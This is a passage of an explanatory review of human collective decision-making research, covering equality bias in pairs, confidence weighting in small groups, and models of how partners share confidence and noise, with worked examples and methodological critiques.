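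If both men had known that one of them had a harder display, deferring to the other would have been easy, since struggling with a worse picture is no embarrassment. Because the handicap was secret, the weaker man had only his results and his own feeling of uncertainty to go on. The experiment therefore tests whether people notice a difference in performance when they have no obvious reason to expect one. The researchers handicapped the man who was already weaker, which widened a natural gap but didn't separate low competence from any personality traits that go with it. Giving the harder display to a randomly chosen partner would have separated them.

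The last experiment offered the men money for correct joint decisions, and they still shared influence almost equally. Without money at stake, they might have shared decisions evenly just to be pleasant to a stranger during a tedious task, but now that courtesy could lose them money. Bahador Bahrami, the study's senior author, said of the equal sharing, "Incredibly, this still continued when people were rewarded with real money."

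The result is easier to believe if the men didn't know how to do better. An incentive can make people try harder, but it doesn't help them judge how reliable a partner's "5" is. The men may also have valued getting along more than the bonus. Bahrami suggested that people may avoid taking sole responsibility for a decision, or fear excluding a partner or being excluded. Neither the money nor the tally would necessarily remove these motives. But the two experiments make it hard to argue that the men simply didn't know who was better or didn't care about being right.

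Feedback has also failed to change how partners weigh each other's opinions in a very different task. Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011), in *Two to Tango*, asked pairs to estimate quantities and found that people gave too little weight to their partner's estimates, especially those far from their own. Telling people how accurate they had been neither increased that weight nor improved later estimates. People here erred by favouring themselves, not by treating their partner as an equal, so feedback may fail because people find it hard to use a record of accuracy to change how they weigh opinions, whatever their initial bias.

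### How far the result reaches

Equality bias turned up in Denmark, Iran and China, so one country's manners are unlikely to be responsible. According to the press release, the bias "appears to be a universal human trait", because the three countries didn't differ significantly. But 49 pairs average about 16 per country. Comparing two groups of that size would usually reveal a difference of one standard deviation and would usually miss one half that size. Cultures could therefore vary a fair amount in how evenly they share influence without the study detecting it.

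All the participants were men, who worked in pairs and looked for faint targets on a screen. Women or mixed pairs might weigh a partner's opinion differently. Nobody has a reputation for this task, either. A person who has spent years learning to read X-rays can point to a qualification, and colleagues will have formed a view of how good they are. In the laboratory, the better observer was better for no visible reason, so his partner may have attributed his lead to luck. Bahrami's example of housemates choosing a utility supplier is closer to ordinary life, but a housemate who understands tariffs can explain why one is cheaper, while an observer can't explain why a circle looked darker.

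The more recent *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* used a visual search task, in which people look for a target among distractors, and let the partners discuss their disagreements instead of appointing an arbitrator. When the partners first made private decisions, they again showed equality bias. In a second experiment, the researchers covertly added noise to one partner's display, which made the pair's decisions worse. So the bias doesn't depend on contrast judgments or on giving one partner the final say.

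The same study also had pairs skip the private decisions and negotiate a joint answer from the start. Pairs that had gained nothing from working together under the first procedure did better under this one. Their improvement may not be due to the new procedure, because pairs selected for a poor result tend to improve on their next attempt whatever they do. The second experiment is more convincing because the researchers created the unequal pairs themselves by adding noise, and these pairs also did better when they negotiated from the start. This suggests that committing to an answer in private may be one reason people split influence evenly. Every trial in the experiments by Mahmoodi and colleagues began with such a commitment.

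*Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* gives a reason to be cautious when interpreting equal influence. It compared 18 pairs of younger adolescents with 16 pairs of older ones. Participants chose their own answer about half of the time (48.7% in the younger group and 47.4% in the older), although their abilities were far from equal. The weaker member was on average about 70% as sensitive as the better one in the younger pairs and about 76% as sensitive in the older pairs.

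Although their members had equal influence, these pairs did better on average than their better members. Joint sensitivity averaged 1.13 times the better member's in the younger pairs and 1.25 times in the older pairs. Both gains were statistically significant, but the difference between the age groups wasn't. Two people can each win half of their disagreements and still gain a lot from working together, as long as each tends to win when they are right. The 50% figure for the weaker men in the 2015 experiments would not be a concern if their pairs had shown a similar gain. The evidence of bias in those experiments comes from comparing the fitted weights with the optimal ones, so it is only as reliable as the model used to calculate them.

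It doesn't follow from the findings that people with similar levels of competence make the best decision-making groups, as the press release suggests on the grounds that nobody's opinion then gets more weight than it should. Suppose two people are right 90% and 60% of the time and settle disagreements by tossing a coin, the most extreme form of equal weighting. They will be right 75% of the time. Two people who are each right 70% of the time will still be right only 70% of the time if they use the same method. The unequal pair does better even though it wastes much of its better member's ability. Similarity reduces what a pair loses through equality bias, but a manager choosing a team should care more about how good the members are.

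### From pairs to populations

In *Kinetic models of collective decision-making in the presence of equality bias*, Pareschi, Vellucci and Zanella (2018) used these findings to build a mathematical model of how equality bias might affect a large population. They borrowed their method from the physics of gases. Agents meet in pairs, as molecules collide, and each meeting shifts their opinions. An opinion is a number between −1 and 1, with the ends representing the two possible decisions, one of which is correct.

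Three things change an agent's opinion in a meeting. The agent drifts towards the correct decision at a rate that depends on its competence, moves some of the way towards the other agent's opinion, and takes a small random step. Competence also changes over time, as agents forget, learn from more competent agents and pick up knowledge from their surroundings. In one version of the model, the pull of the other agent's opinion is proportional to

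R = 1 / (1 + e^(c(x − x*)))

where x is the agent's own competence, x* is the other's, and c determines how sharply agents respond to the difference. Take c = 10, and let an agent with a competence of 0.8 meet one with 0.3. The first has an R of less than 0.01 and hardly moves, while the second has an R of more than 0.99 and moves strongly towards the first.

To introduce equality bias, Pareschi and colleagues replace actual competence with perceived competence. They model perceived competence on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the reported tendency of unskilled people to overrate themselves and of skilled people to underrate themselves. For example, if the two agents perceive their competence as 0.55 and 0.45, the better one's R rises to 0.27 and the weaker one's falls to 0.73. The better agent now moves considerably towards the other's opinion at every meeting. In simulations, this led the population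 to worse decisions.

The effect here depends on how sharply agents respond to differences in perceived competence. If they always followed whichever partner seemed more competent, bringing the perceived levels closer together would change nothing, so long as the better agent still seemed better. For the same reason, moderately flattened weights do no harm to a pair choosing between two answers. In the example that Pareschi and colleagues plot, however, perceived competence peaks at an actual competence of 0.3 and dips at 0.4, so the function not only evens agents out but also makes some appear less competent than others they surpass.

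The model is also built on the assumption that agents share influence too evenly because they misperceive competence. The experiments provide evidence against this. The men who saw a running tally of their scores had little room to misperceive competence, yet they weighted each other almost equally. A model closer to those results would have agents who know which of them is better but fail to act on it.

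In *Microscopic modeling and analysis of collective decision making*, Vellucci and Zanella (2017) wanted a version simple enough to prove theorems about. They divide the agents into a competent group and an incompetent one and compare different patterns of influence. Suppose that three competent agents start with an opinion of 0.8, seven incompetent ones start with −0.2, and nobody changes group.

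| Who influences whom | Where everyone's opinion ends up |
|---|---|
| Incompetent agents follow competent ones, and not the reverse | 0.8 |
| Everyone influences everyone equally | 0.1 |
| Competent agents follow incompetent ones, and not the reverse | −0.2 |

Vellucci and Zanella use the last pattern to represent equality bias, and prove that it leads to suboptimal decisions. But in that pattern competent agents defer to incompetent ones who ignore them, which is much stronger than equality. In the table, equal influence produces a weak opinion on the competent agents' side, and only the reversed pattern moves the population to the other side. The experiments showed nothing resembling that deference. The better man's answer still won slightly more than half of all disagreements, and the weaker man adopted it about half of the time when he was the arbitrator.

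Vellucci and Zanella also define the best decision narrowly, calling a collective decision optimal if it matches the opinion of the most competent agent. That standard is right for two people who know nothing about each other's confidence, but it can be a poor one in a large population, because many moderately accurate judges can be far more accurate together than the best of them is alone. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. Replacing one of them with someone who is right 70% of the time, and then following only that person, would lower the population's accuracy to 70%, even though its decision would count as optimal in this model.

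## How groups of three or more weigh confidence

The decisions of a group of three can show how strongly its members weigh confidence, unlike those of a pair, which are the same however much extra weight the more confident partner gets.

Suppose one member is 80% sure of an answer and the other two, who are as confident as each other, favour the opposite answer. A majority vote picks the pair's answer however confident they are, while the highest-confidence rule picks the first member's answer as long as the others are less than 80% sure. The confidence-weighted majority vote switches to the pair's answer when they reach 67% each, because two independent votes at odds of 2 to 1 exactly balance one vote at 4 to 1. An experimenter can therefore measure how much weight a real group gives to confidence by finding the point at which it switches.

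### Seven groups judging coins

Meyen and colleagues looked for that point by giving their coin task to 21 students in seven groups of three. On each trial, every member saw a separate sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue disks, all generated by the same coin, which was either fair or biased. Each disk appeared for a tenth of a second, too briefly for anyone to calculate probabilities. The students privately judged which coin it was and rated their confidence. Then they talked for at least half a minute, and usually no more than two, before giving a joint answer and confidence rating. A lottery paid up to €0.60 per trial, and a group had the best chance of winning if its stated confidence matched its real chance of being right.

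The researchers rotated the sequences among the members, so nobody had the best evidence every time. The experiment therefore tests whether groups use differences in confidence on a particular question, not whether they recognise a member who is usually better.

Each group completed 12 trials, seeing each of four scenarios three times. The percentages in the table are the confidence a perfect observer would have.

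| Scenario | The three members' evidence | Majority vote | Best answer from all the disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | fair 87%, fair 70%, fair 62% | fair | fair, 96% |
| II | biased 76%, fair 51%, fair 51% | fair | biased, 75% |
| III | biased 88%, biased 54%, fair 81% | biased | biased, 66% |
| IV | fair 81%, biased 58%, biased 72% | biased | fair, 54% |

In Scenarios II and IV, one confident member should outweigh the other two, so these are the trials that distinguish confidence weighting from majority voting. They don't distinguish confidence weighting from the highest-confidence rule. The member with the strongest evidence has the best answer in all four scenarios, so a group that always followed its most confident member would have chosen as well as one that weighted everyone perfectly.

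The groups' joint confidence helps show whether they took account of dissent. In Scenario III, a group that adopted its most confident member's view would presumably be 88% sure, while one that also took account of the dissenter's 81% confidence should be only 66% sure.

### The equality and group-confidence parameters

To measure how far a group departed from the optimal rule, Meyen and colleagues added two adjustable numbers to it. The equality parameter, β, is an exponent on each vote's log-odds weight w. The group adds up w^β for the votes on each side and adopts the answer with the larger total. If S is the difference between the totals, the group's stated confidence should be

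group confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−γS))

where γ is the group-confidence parameter, which has nothing to do with the partner weight that other researchers also write as γ.

When β is 1, the weights are optimal. When β is 0, every vote has a weight of 1 and the group takes a majority vote. Between 0 and 1, votes above about 73% confidence, where the log odds equal 1, get less than their optimal weight, and votes below it get more. When β is very large, the most confident member decides alone. For the member who is 80% sure and faces two equally confident opponents, the switching point moves as follows.

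| β | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at which the two opponents win | just over 50% | 59% | 62% | 67% | 73% | just under 80% |

The group-confidence parameter, γ, changes how confident the group says it is, but not which answer it chooses. If the votes justify 75% confidence, a group with optimal weights and a γ of 0.5 will report about 63%.

In Scenario IV, changing β can reverse the group's decision. One member's evidence favors the fair coin at 81%, while the other two members' evidence favors the biased coin at 72% and 58%.

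| | Weight when β = 1 | Weight when β = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, 81% | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| Biased coin, 72% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Biased coin, 58% | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Total for the biased coin | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| Decision | fair | biased |

With optimal weights, the lone voter wins narrowly. With a β of 0.67, the voter at 58% counts for about 50% more, and the majority wins. The outcome changes at a β of about 0.8.

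The reversal lowers the group's chance of being right only from 54% to 46%, because the evidence was almost evenly balanced. In Scenario II, where the confident member's answer is much more likely to be right than the majority's, β would have to fall to about 0.2 before the group sided with the majority.

If the members' confidence were perfectly accurate, a group with optimal weights would pick the right coin on about 73% of trials across the four scenarios. A group with a β of 0.67 would be right on about 71%, and a group using a majority vote on only 58%. A moderate equality bias mostly changes close decisions, so a group can show a clear bias and still get most of the accuracy that weighing confidence adds over a majority vote.

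### What the groups did

Meyen and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it matched the answer that all the disks together supported, even if the other coin had produced them. By that standard, the real groups were right on 64 of 84 decisions, or 76.2%. The researchers also applied two voting rules to the students' private answers. The confidence-weighted majority vote was right 76.2% of the time, and a simple majority vote was right 66.7% of the time, or on 56 decisions.

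Perfect observers would have scored 100% with the weighted rule and 50% with a majority vote. The students' mistakes narrowed this gap. In Scenario II, for example, two members were almost guessing, and the majority was right if either happened to say "biased".

The real groups beat the majority vote by only eight decisions. This difference was not statistically significant on a t-test (p = 0.084), although an exact binomial test gave p = 0.016. The groups' tie with the weighted rule does not show that they weighted votes optimally, since the groups and the rule could have made different mistakes and still scored the same.

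The fitted model gives more detail because it uses the groups' stated confidence as well as their choices. The average β was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.95), which is between majority voting and optimal weighting.

Estimates of β can't be negative, so random error could make their average positive even if the groups ignored confidence. To check for this, Meyen and colleagues shuffled the confidence ratings, so that they no longer had anything to do with the groups' decisions, and estimated β again. They did this 1,000 times, and 95% of the estimates were below 0.4, compared with 0.67 for the real ratings. A model that ignored confidence by fixing β at 0 also fitted the data far worse, with a Bayes factor of more than 1,000 against it.

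The evidence that β is below 1 is much weaker. The researchers compared their full model with one that fixed β at 1 for every group, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a model on how well it fits and subtracts a penalty for each adjustable number. The Bayes factor for the full model was 0.71, so the data slightly favoured optimal weighting (β = 1).

A likelihood test, which considers fit without that penalty, favoured letting β vary (p = 0.018). But this was a test of whether any of the seven groups departed from 1 in either direction, not whether groups in general fall below 1. Each group made only 12 decisions, so the individual estimates of β were imprecise, and Meyen and colleagues call for larger samples. The groups clearly used confidence and probably used it too little, but 84 decisions are not enough to be sure that they underused it.

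The groups' underconfidence is better established. A model that fixed γ at 1 fitted much worse than the full model, again with a Bayes factor of more than 1,000. The paper reports an average γ of 0.53, a median of 0.62, and quartiles of 0.55 and 0.74. At least one of these figures is wrong, because seven numbers with those quartiles must average more than 0.53, but all of them are far below 1.

With a β of 0.67 and a γ of 0.53, a group in Scenario I would report about 83% confidence when its evidence justified 96%. All three members had evidence for the same coin, but the group would be less confident than the strongest member's evidence justified by itself. This caution didn't make the groups' answers worse, but it reduced their chances in the lottery.

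### Could the confidence reports be to blame?

The equality parameter compares a group's behaviour with the numbers its members wrote down in private. Those numbers were noisy and too close together.

On average, a student whose sequence justified 50% confidence reported about 55%, and each additional point of justified confidence raised the report by only 0.78 points. In Scenario IV, typical reports would therefore be 79% for the fair coin, and 72% and 61% for the biased one. With these reports, the group would narrowly choose the wrong coin even under a confidence-weighted majority vote, by 1.41 to 1.34. Members' own reports can thus cause a group to treat strong and weak evidence too equally before discussion begins.

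This compression doesn't explain why β was below 1. A group that weighted the compressed numbers perfectly would still have a β of 1, because β measures how the group uses the numbers its members report. If members conveyed more in the discussion than they had written down, for instance by mentioning that nearly all their disks were blue, the group would respond to larger differences than the reports contained, and β would be above 1.

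Noise is a more serious problem. The students' reports scattered around the justified values with a standard deviation of 13 points. Some of this scatter came from misjudging the disks, which would affect a student's report and what they told the group in the same way. But some of it may have come from turning a feeling into a number. A student who feels about 70% sure might mark 60% on one trial and 80% on another, while sounding equally sure to the group both times. The analysis would then show the group ignoring a 20-point difference in confidence that did not exist.

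The shuffled data are an extreme case of this, because the numbers had nothing to do with what the groups heard. The estimates of β were then usually below 0.4. Numbers that are only partly inaccurate should produce estimates between that and the true value, so a group with optimal weights could appear to have a β below 1. Meyen and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of noise.

People may, however, share confidence in conversation that a rating scale fails to record. In a study of lie detection by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley, people's confidence ratings on a nine-point scale were badly calibrated, yet real groups did better than a simulated majority vote. One explanation Meyen and colleagues offer is that the members conveyed well-calibrated confidence when they talked.

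Örnólfsson and colleagues simulated a related problem, in which one member systematically overstates or understates their confidence. Their model has no β, but it estimates how much weight members give one another. When one simulated member understated their confidence, the model underestimated how much the others relied on their own opinions. Misreporting could also make the weights look more or less equal than they were. Mild distortions, like most of those in the researchers' own data, had little effect. The simulations don't show how random noise affects β, but they show that errors in reported confidence can be mistaken for differences in how members weigh opinions.

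Meyen and colleagues propose a stronger test. If three members each have evidence that makes the same coin 59% likely, the group should be 75% sure of that coin. The group should also be 75% sure in Scenario II, where one member has evidence worth 76% for one coin and the other two each have evidence worth 51% for the other. The researchers predict, but didn't test, that real groups will be more confident when the evidence is evenly spread. With their average values for β and γ, the model gives about 69% for the even group and 61% for the uneven one.

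The experimenter controls the evidence through the disks, so the comparison between the groups doesn't depend on the private ratings. But compressed confidence would produce the same pattern. Going by the students' typical reports, the three members at 59% would each say 62%, while the uneven group would say 75%, 56% and 56%. Even with perfect weighting, the first group should then be 81% sure and the second only 66%. To find out whether discussion itself makes the weighting more equal, the researchers would still need to ask members privately how sure they were.

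### When groups can simply vote

Two people who disagree have to talk or toss a coin, but three people can settle any question with two possible answers by counting votes. In *Information-Sharing in Three Interacting Minds Solving a Simple Perceptual Task*, Denkiewicz, Rączaszek-Leonardi and colleagues (2013) found that groups of three seemed to decide by majority vote.

Fifteen groups of acquaintances in Warsaw did 288 trials of a contrast task like the one used with pairs. After everyone had answered alone, a screen showed the three answers. If they differed, the group discussed them freely and agreed on one. Everyone then learned who had been right.

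The researchers calculated how sensitive each group should be under different ways of combining opinions, and compared this with its actual sensitivity. They didn't ask for confidence ratings. For three equally good members, majority voting should make the group 1.5 times as sensitive as one member. If the members share confidence by adding up how strong the signal looked to each of them relative to their own noise, the group should be about 1.73 times as sensitive as one member.

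| Method of deciding | Groups' actual sensitivity as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|
| Pick one member's answer at random | 142% |
| Majority vote | 95% |
| Follow the best member | 93% |
| Share confidence | 82% |

The groups clearly did better than picking at random would have, and worse than sharing confidence would have. Their overall results were statistically consistent with both voting and following the best member, but the individual trials fit voting better. The group's answer matched the majority's on about 255 of the 288 trials, and the best member's on about 219.

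That still leaves around 33 trials, or 12% of the total, on which a lone member prevailed. Lone members must have prevailed in a larger share of the disagreements, because the total includes unanimous answers, which went through without discussion. So the groups didn't follow the majority mechanically. But they did no better than a simple vote, and they should have if they had given way to lone members mainly when those members were right.

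Differences in procedure could explain why these groups seemed to use confidence so little while the students judging coins used it considerably. The Warsaw sessions lasted 44 minutes on average, which leaves about nine seconds for each trial, including the displays and feedback. The students judging coins had to talk for at least 30 seconds. They could also win money for judging their joint confidence accurately, whereas the Warsaw groups received a fixed payment. The students had also just rated their confidence numerically, so they had numbers ready to compare.

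Denkiewicz and colleagues suggest that voting was tempting because it was quick, fairly accurate and socially acceptable, and because the task was somewhat tedious. A lone dissenter could also give in to the majority without being blamed later. On this view, a third member can make a group less accurate by making it easy to avoid discussing how sure everyone is. Nobody varied the time or the payment within either experiment, so it is unclear which of the differences mattered.

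The contrast also gives reason to doubt that a single fixed number such as β can describe a group. *Flexible human collective wisdom* points out that earlier research assumed a group always combines opinions in the same way. In that study's tasks, the optimal rule often favors the minority's answer, but majority voting still does better than chance. A group could keep voting on such tasks for a long time without noticing a problem, because it would usually be right.

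### Ranking survival items

Hamada, Nakayama and Saiki (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation*, studied a more complicated decision and found even less sign that groups use confidence. They asked 119 students at a Japanese university to imagine that their spaceship had crashed on the moon, 200 miles from the mothership. The students ranked 15 salvaged items, including water, a star map and a box of matches, by usefulness for survival. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in each item's position. Then they formed six groups of four and 19 groups of five, and each group agreed on a ranking.

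The researchers scored each ranking by how far it placed the items from the positions NASA experts had given them. A score of 0 is perfect and 112 is the worst possible.

To estimate how much the groups used confidence, Hamada and colleagues first combined the members' private rankings by computer. An item got 15 points from a member who ranked it first, 14 from one who ranked it second, and so on. The program multiplied the points by a weight that depended on the member's confidence, and then ranked the items by their totals. For a member with confidence y, the weight was

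e^(ky) divided by the sum of e^(ky) over all the members

where k is the sensitivity to confidence. This is how it would divide influence among three people who rate their confidence at 1, 3 and 5.

| k | Confidence 1 | Confidence 3 | Confidence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 1 | 2% | 12% | 87% |

For each group, the researchers tried values of k from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5 and chose the one that best fitted the group's result. The best value was 0 in 16 of the 25 groups (64%). It was 0.5 in five groups, 1 in two groups and 2 in the remaining two.

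The method can't show that most of the groups ignored confidence. The researchers chose the k whose ranking had the error score closest to the group's, without checking whether the two rankings were alike. A ranking that swaps only the top two items and one that swaps only the bottom two both have an error of 2, though they disagree about four items. A best-fitting k of 0 therefore means only that the unweighted ranking was about as accurate as the group's, and the group may still have given some members more weight than others.

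The method may even have favoured a k of 0. The groups' average error was 36.9, compared with 40.0 for the unweighted rankings (k = 0) and 41.1 for those with a k of 1. These differences weren't statistically significant, but they affect the fit. When a group did better than every computed ranking, the closest match was the most accurate of those rankings. That would often have been the unweighted one, however the group had reached its decision, because weighting didn't make the rankings more accurate on average in groups of this size.

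The steps between values of k were also large. Even with a k of 0.5, a member who rates their confidence at 5 has more than seven times the weight of one who rates it at 1. A group that gave confident members only slightly more influence would probably have been assigned a k of 0.

Even if the groups did ignore confidence, they would have lost little, because the students' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. An extra point of confidence was associated with an error only about 0.1 places smaller, while the average error was about three places per item. This relationship was not significant once the researchers allowed it to differ from item to item. When confidence is this uninformative, nearly equal weights are close to optimal, so using them isn't equality bias. By contrast, the coin-judging students' reported confidence had an average correlation of 0.73 with the confidence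 their evidence justified.

Hamada and colleagues ran simulations with random samples of the same students. They found that confidence weighting began to help as groups grew towards 50 members, and that it worked best with a k of about 1 to 2. Small differences in reliability may become useful when there are many opinions to average, but four or five people are too few for that.

The instructions may have reduced the role of confidence as well. The researchers told the groups not to vote, to enter a position only when everyone agreed on it, and not to give in merely to avoid conflict. This encouraged people to argue about reasons. A student who points out that matches won't burn without oxygen can convince the others whether they privately rated their confidence a 2 or a 5. In the coin task, members had only an impression of a rapid stream of disks, so they could tell the others little beyond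 which answer it favored and how strongly.

### More recent studies of larger groups

*Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* (Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 pairs, 14 groups of three and 13 groups of four on the same task at a university in Brussels. A screen flashed four striped patches, and participants had to find the one that tilted the other way. Each person privately chose a patch and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Then, without talking or seeing one another's faces, they dragged markers across a shared touchscreen until all the markers reached the same answer.

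More confident participants moved faster towards their chosen answer, and the group was more likely to end up at that answer. Confidence had less influence in larger groups, but mostly among people who were wrong. For people who were right, the fitted effect of confidence hardly changed with group size. The decline may not reflect a growing equality bias, because a confident person who is wrong is likely to face more people who are right in a group of four than in a pair, and even optimal weighting would often overrule them. Coucke and colleagues didn't compare the groups' decisions with an optimal rule, so their results don't show whether confidence had too little influence.

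In groups of three, a majority got its way on 46.2% of trials and a minority on 34.5%. Most of the minority victories could have come from groups that had no majority to overrule. The task had four possible answers, so all three members could disagree, and whoever prevailed then counted as a minority. If each person were right half the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other answers, all three would disagree on about 28% of trials. This may explain why minorities prevailed more often here than in Warsaw, where the figure was 12%.

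Influence depended on accuracy as well as confidence. Participants who were more accurate over the whole session got their way more often, even after the researchers accounted for whether they were right on a given trial. This suggests that the groups gave some weight to competence, though it doesn't show whether they gave it enough. The groups were more accurate than their average member but less accurate than their best one.

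Influence can also be uneven for reasons that have little to do with who is right. In the quiz experiment by Örnólfsson and colleagues, ten groups of three discussed 28 questions at a time and then answered them again individually, so the researchers could estimate how much each person had relied on each member's original confidence. The weights varied widely from person to person. They also seemed more equal in quiet than in loud background noise, but this difference disappeared when the researchers left out two groups with unusual results. Their model gives a member's confidence the same weight whether or not anyone agrees, but they think a majority probably has some extra influence of its own. If so, a model with a β could count that extra influence as equality bias, because both give a majority more influence than its members' confidence justifies.

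Practice may help groups to combine what they know. Coucke and colleagues' groups made more accurate decisions in the second half of the session than in the first, although their members' private answers had not significantly improved. They had 64 trials together, with feedback after each one. The students judging coins had only 12 trials, plus three for practice, so their β of 0.67 comes from people who had little experience of working together.

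## What partners of unequal ability can tell each other

Equality bias is one explanation for why very unequal pairs make poor decisions. Another is that the partners make sensible use of what they tell each other, but don't share how noisy each person's perception is.

Suppose Emil and Jonas are again judging which of two displays contained a faint target. Each gets an impression of the target's strength, which is positive if it favours the second display and negative if it favours the first. Random noise typically shifts Emil's impressions by about 1 unit and Jonas's by about 5. On one trial, Emil's impression is +1 and Jonas's is −6.

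If they knew both the strength of each impression and the noise behind it, they would decide most accurately by dividing each strength by the square of its noise and adding the results. That gives +1 for Emil and −0.24 for Jonas, so they should choose the second display, as Emil did. But suppose each man can report only how far his impression stood out from his own noise, measured as strength divided by noise. Emil then reports +1 and Jonas −1.2, and if they add these, they will choose as Jonas did. Emil can't tell whether Jonas's −1.2 comes from a modest impression and sharp eyes or from a strong impression and poor eyes.

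### Two models of sharing

In 2001, Sorkin, Hays and West proposed a model in which partners share strength and noise separately. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* notes that researchers use the same model for how one brain combines sight and touch. The model predicted the gains that groups made in Sorkin's own experiments, although larger groups improved more slowly than it implied. In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues instead proposed the weighted confidence sharing model, in which each partner shares only the ratio of strength to noise and the pair adds the two ratios.

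Both models predict the pair's sensitivity from its members' sensitivities, s₁ and s₂, which are inversely proportional to their noise. When people report ratios, everyone's noise has a typical size of 1, and a target adds an amount proportional to the person's sensitivity. Adding two ratios gives a signal of s₁ + s₂. The noise grows only to √2, because independent errors sometimes cancel out. Under weighted confidence sharing, then,

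pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Partners who also know each other's noise can multiply each ratio by the sensitivity of the person who reported it before adding. The signal is then s₁² + s₂² and the noise is the square root of that sum, so

pair's sensitivity = √(s₁² + s₂²)

The table compares the two models when the better member has a sensitivity of 1. The percentages show how often the pair would be right about targets that the better member, working alone, gets right 84% of the time.

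| Weaker member's sensitivity | Pair shares strength and noise | Pair shares only the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 (92%) | 1.41 (92%) |
| 0.4 | 1.08 (86%) | 0.99 (84%) |
| 0.2 | 1.02 (85%) | 0.85 (80%) |

Partners of equal ability lose nothing by sharing only the ratio, because they have the same noise. When the weaker member's sensitivity is a fifth of his partner's, his ratio adds just as much noise to the total but only a fifth as much signal.

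The pair does worse than its better member when (s₁ + s₂) / √2 is less than s₁. Dividing by s₁ and rearranging gives

s₂ / s₁ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

If the weaker member is less than about 41% as sensitive as the better one, the better one does better working alone. The loss is greatest when the weaker member is guessing, and the pair is then 71% as sensitive as the better member. A pair that shares strength and noise separately, and uses both properly, never does worse than its better member.

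Weighted confidence sharing gives the partner's ratio a weight of 1, however unequal the partners are. If Emil multiplied Jonas's ratio by a weight γ instead, the pair's sensitivity would be (s₁ + γs₂) / √(1 + γ²). When Jonas's sensitivity is a fifth of Emil's, the best weight is 0.2, but any positive weight below about 0.42 makes the pair better than Emil alone. Emil would therefore need only a rough idea of how noisy Jonas's perception was to keep the pair from doing worse than he would alone.

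### When one number is enough

Sometimes partners need to share only one number, their confidence. Suppose every target has a strength of 1, and both men know this and know how noisy their own perception is. Emil's impression of +1 then gives him log odds of 2, or 88% confidence. Jonas's impression of −6 gives him log odds of only 0.48, or 62% confidence. If the pair follows the more confident man, it will be as accurate as if they had shared the strength of their impressions and their noise levels separately.

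To arrive at 62%, Jonas has to account for how often noise alone gives him such a strong impression. If he judges only by how much the impression stood out, he will sound too sure. On targets that Emil gets right 84% of the time and Jonas 58%, Jonas's ratio will on average be about 70% as large as Emil's, even though Jonas is close to guessing.

This allowance is harder to make when targets vary in strength, as they did in these experiments, because a strong impression might then come from a strong target. Jonas could reasonably be quite confident. Emil's weak impression of the same target is evidence that it wasn't strong, but Jonas doesn't have that evidence when he forms his opinion. Some information can therefore be lost even when the confidence partners share is well calibrated.

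People may also be unable to separate strength from noise in their own minds. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (Frith, 2012) argues that people are often aware of the results of their mental processes but have very little access to the processes themselves. An observer may feel fairly sure that the target came second without knowing how much of that feeling comes from having seen it clearly.

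### The first tests

Bahrami and colleagues compared the two sharing models with two simpler ones. In one, partners exchange only their answers and toss a coin when they disagree, so the pair's sensitivity is the average of the two partners' sensitivities. In the other, they learn from feedback who is better and always use that person's answer.

In the first experiment, 15 pairs saw identical displays, discussed their disagreements and then learned the right answer. In every pair, the weaker member was more than half as sensitive as the better one. The pairs were more sensitive than their better members (t(14) = 5.24, p < 0.001), so they must have used a better method than tossing a coin or following the better observer.

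*A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* (Hsieh, Fifić and Yang, 2020) reports an experiment with seven pairs in Taiwan, which found no significant link between the partners' similarity and their collective benefit (the pair's sensitivity divided by its better member's; p = 0.37). The experiment couldn't show which sharing model was right, because the weaker member was always more than 60% as sensitive as the better one, and the two models make almost the same predictions for similar partners. If the weaker member is 70% as sensitive, for example, weighted confidence sharing predicts a collective benefit of 1.20, and sharing strength and noise predicts 1.22.

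To create larger differences between partners, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to the displays in a second experiment with 11 pairs. On each trial, one partner, both or neither received the noise, at random. Pairs outperformed their better member when neither had noise (p = 0.007) and when both did (p = 0.03). When only one had noise, pairs showed no reliable gain (p = 0.54), and their sensitivity was clearly lower than the model with separate strength and noise predicted (t(21) = 4.52, p < 0.001). The pairs' sensitivity did not differ significantly from the predictions of weighted confidence sharing in any condition. When one partner was less than 40% as sensitive as the other, the pair usually did worse than its better member.

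Weighted confidence sharing also predicts that collective benefit rises in a straight line with similarity, measured as the weaker member's sensitivity divided by the better member's. The predicted line starts at 0.71 and has a slope of 0.71. The line that best fitted the data started at 0.74, had a slope of 0.60, and reached the break-even point at a similarity of 0.43, close to the predicted 0.41.

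Some of this relationship could be an artefact of how the researchers calculated it. They divided by the better member's sensitivity to get both similarity and collective benefit, so overestimating that sensitivity by chance would lower both figures. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than the losses in the most unequal cases.

Two further experiments tested what partners needed to gain from working together. Fourteen pairs received feedback but could tell each other only their answers, and they did no better than their better members (p = 0.85). Eleven other pairs could talk but received no feedback, and they outperformed their better members (p = 0.022). Feedback may still help pairs gain sooner. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes a study in which pairs without feedback gained nothing at first but eventually caught up with those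 who had it.

Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not rule out the possibility that partners communicated both strength and reliability but used the information badly. The researchers think this is unlikely because they never observed a pair explicitly discussing the two separately.

### Talking and moving a marker

Because the noise in the 2010 experiment switched between partners at random, neither could learn that the other was usually less reliable. The experiments in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (2012) kept the noise on one partner. Pairs of men who already knew each other did 128 practice trials. The researchers then gave the less sensitive man noisy displays on all of the next 128 trials, without telling either man. After every trial, both saw who had been right.

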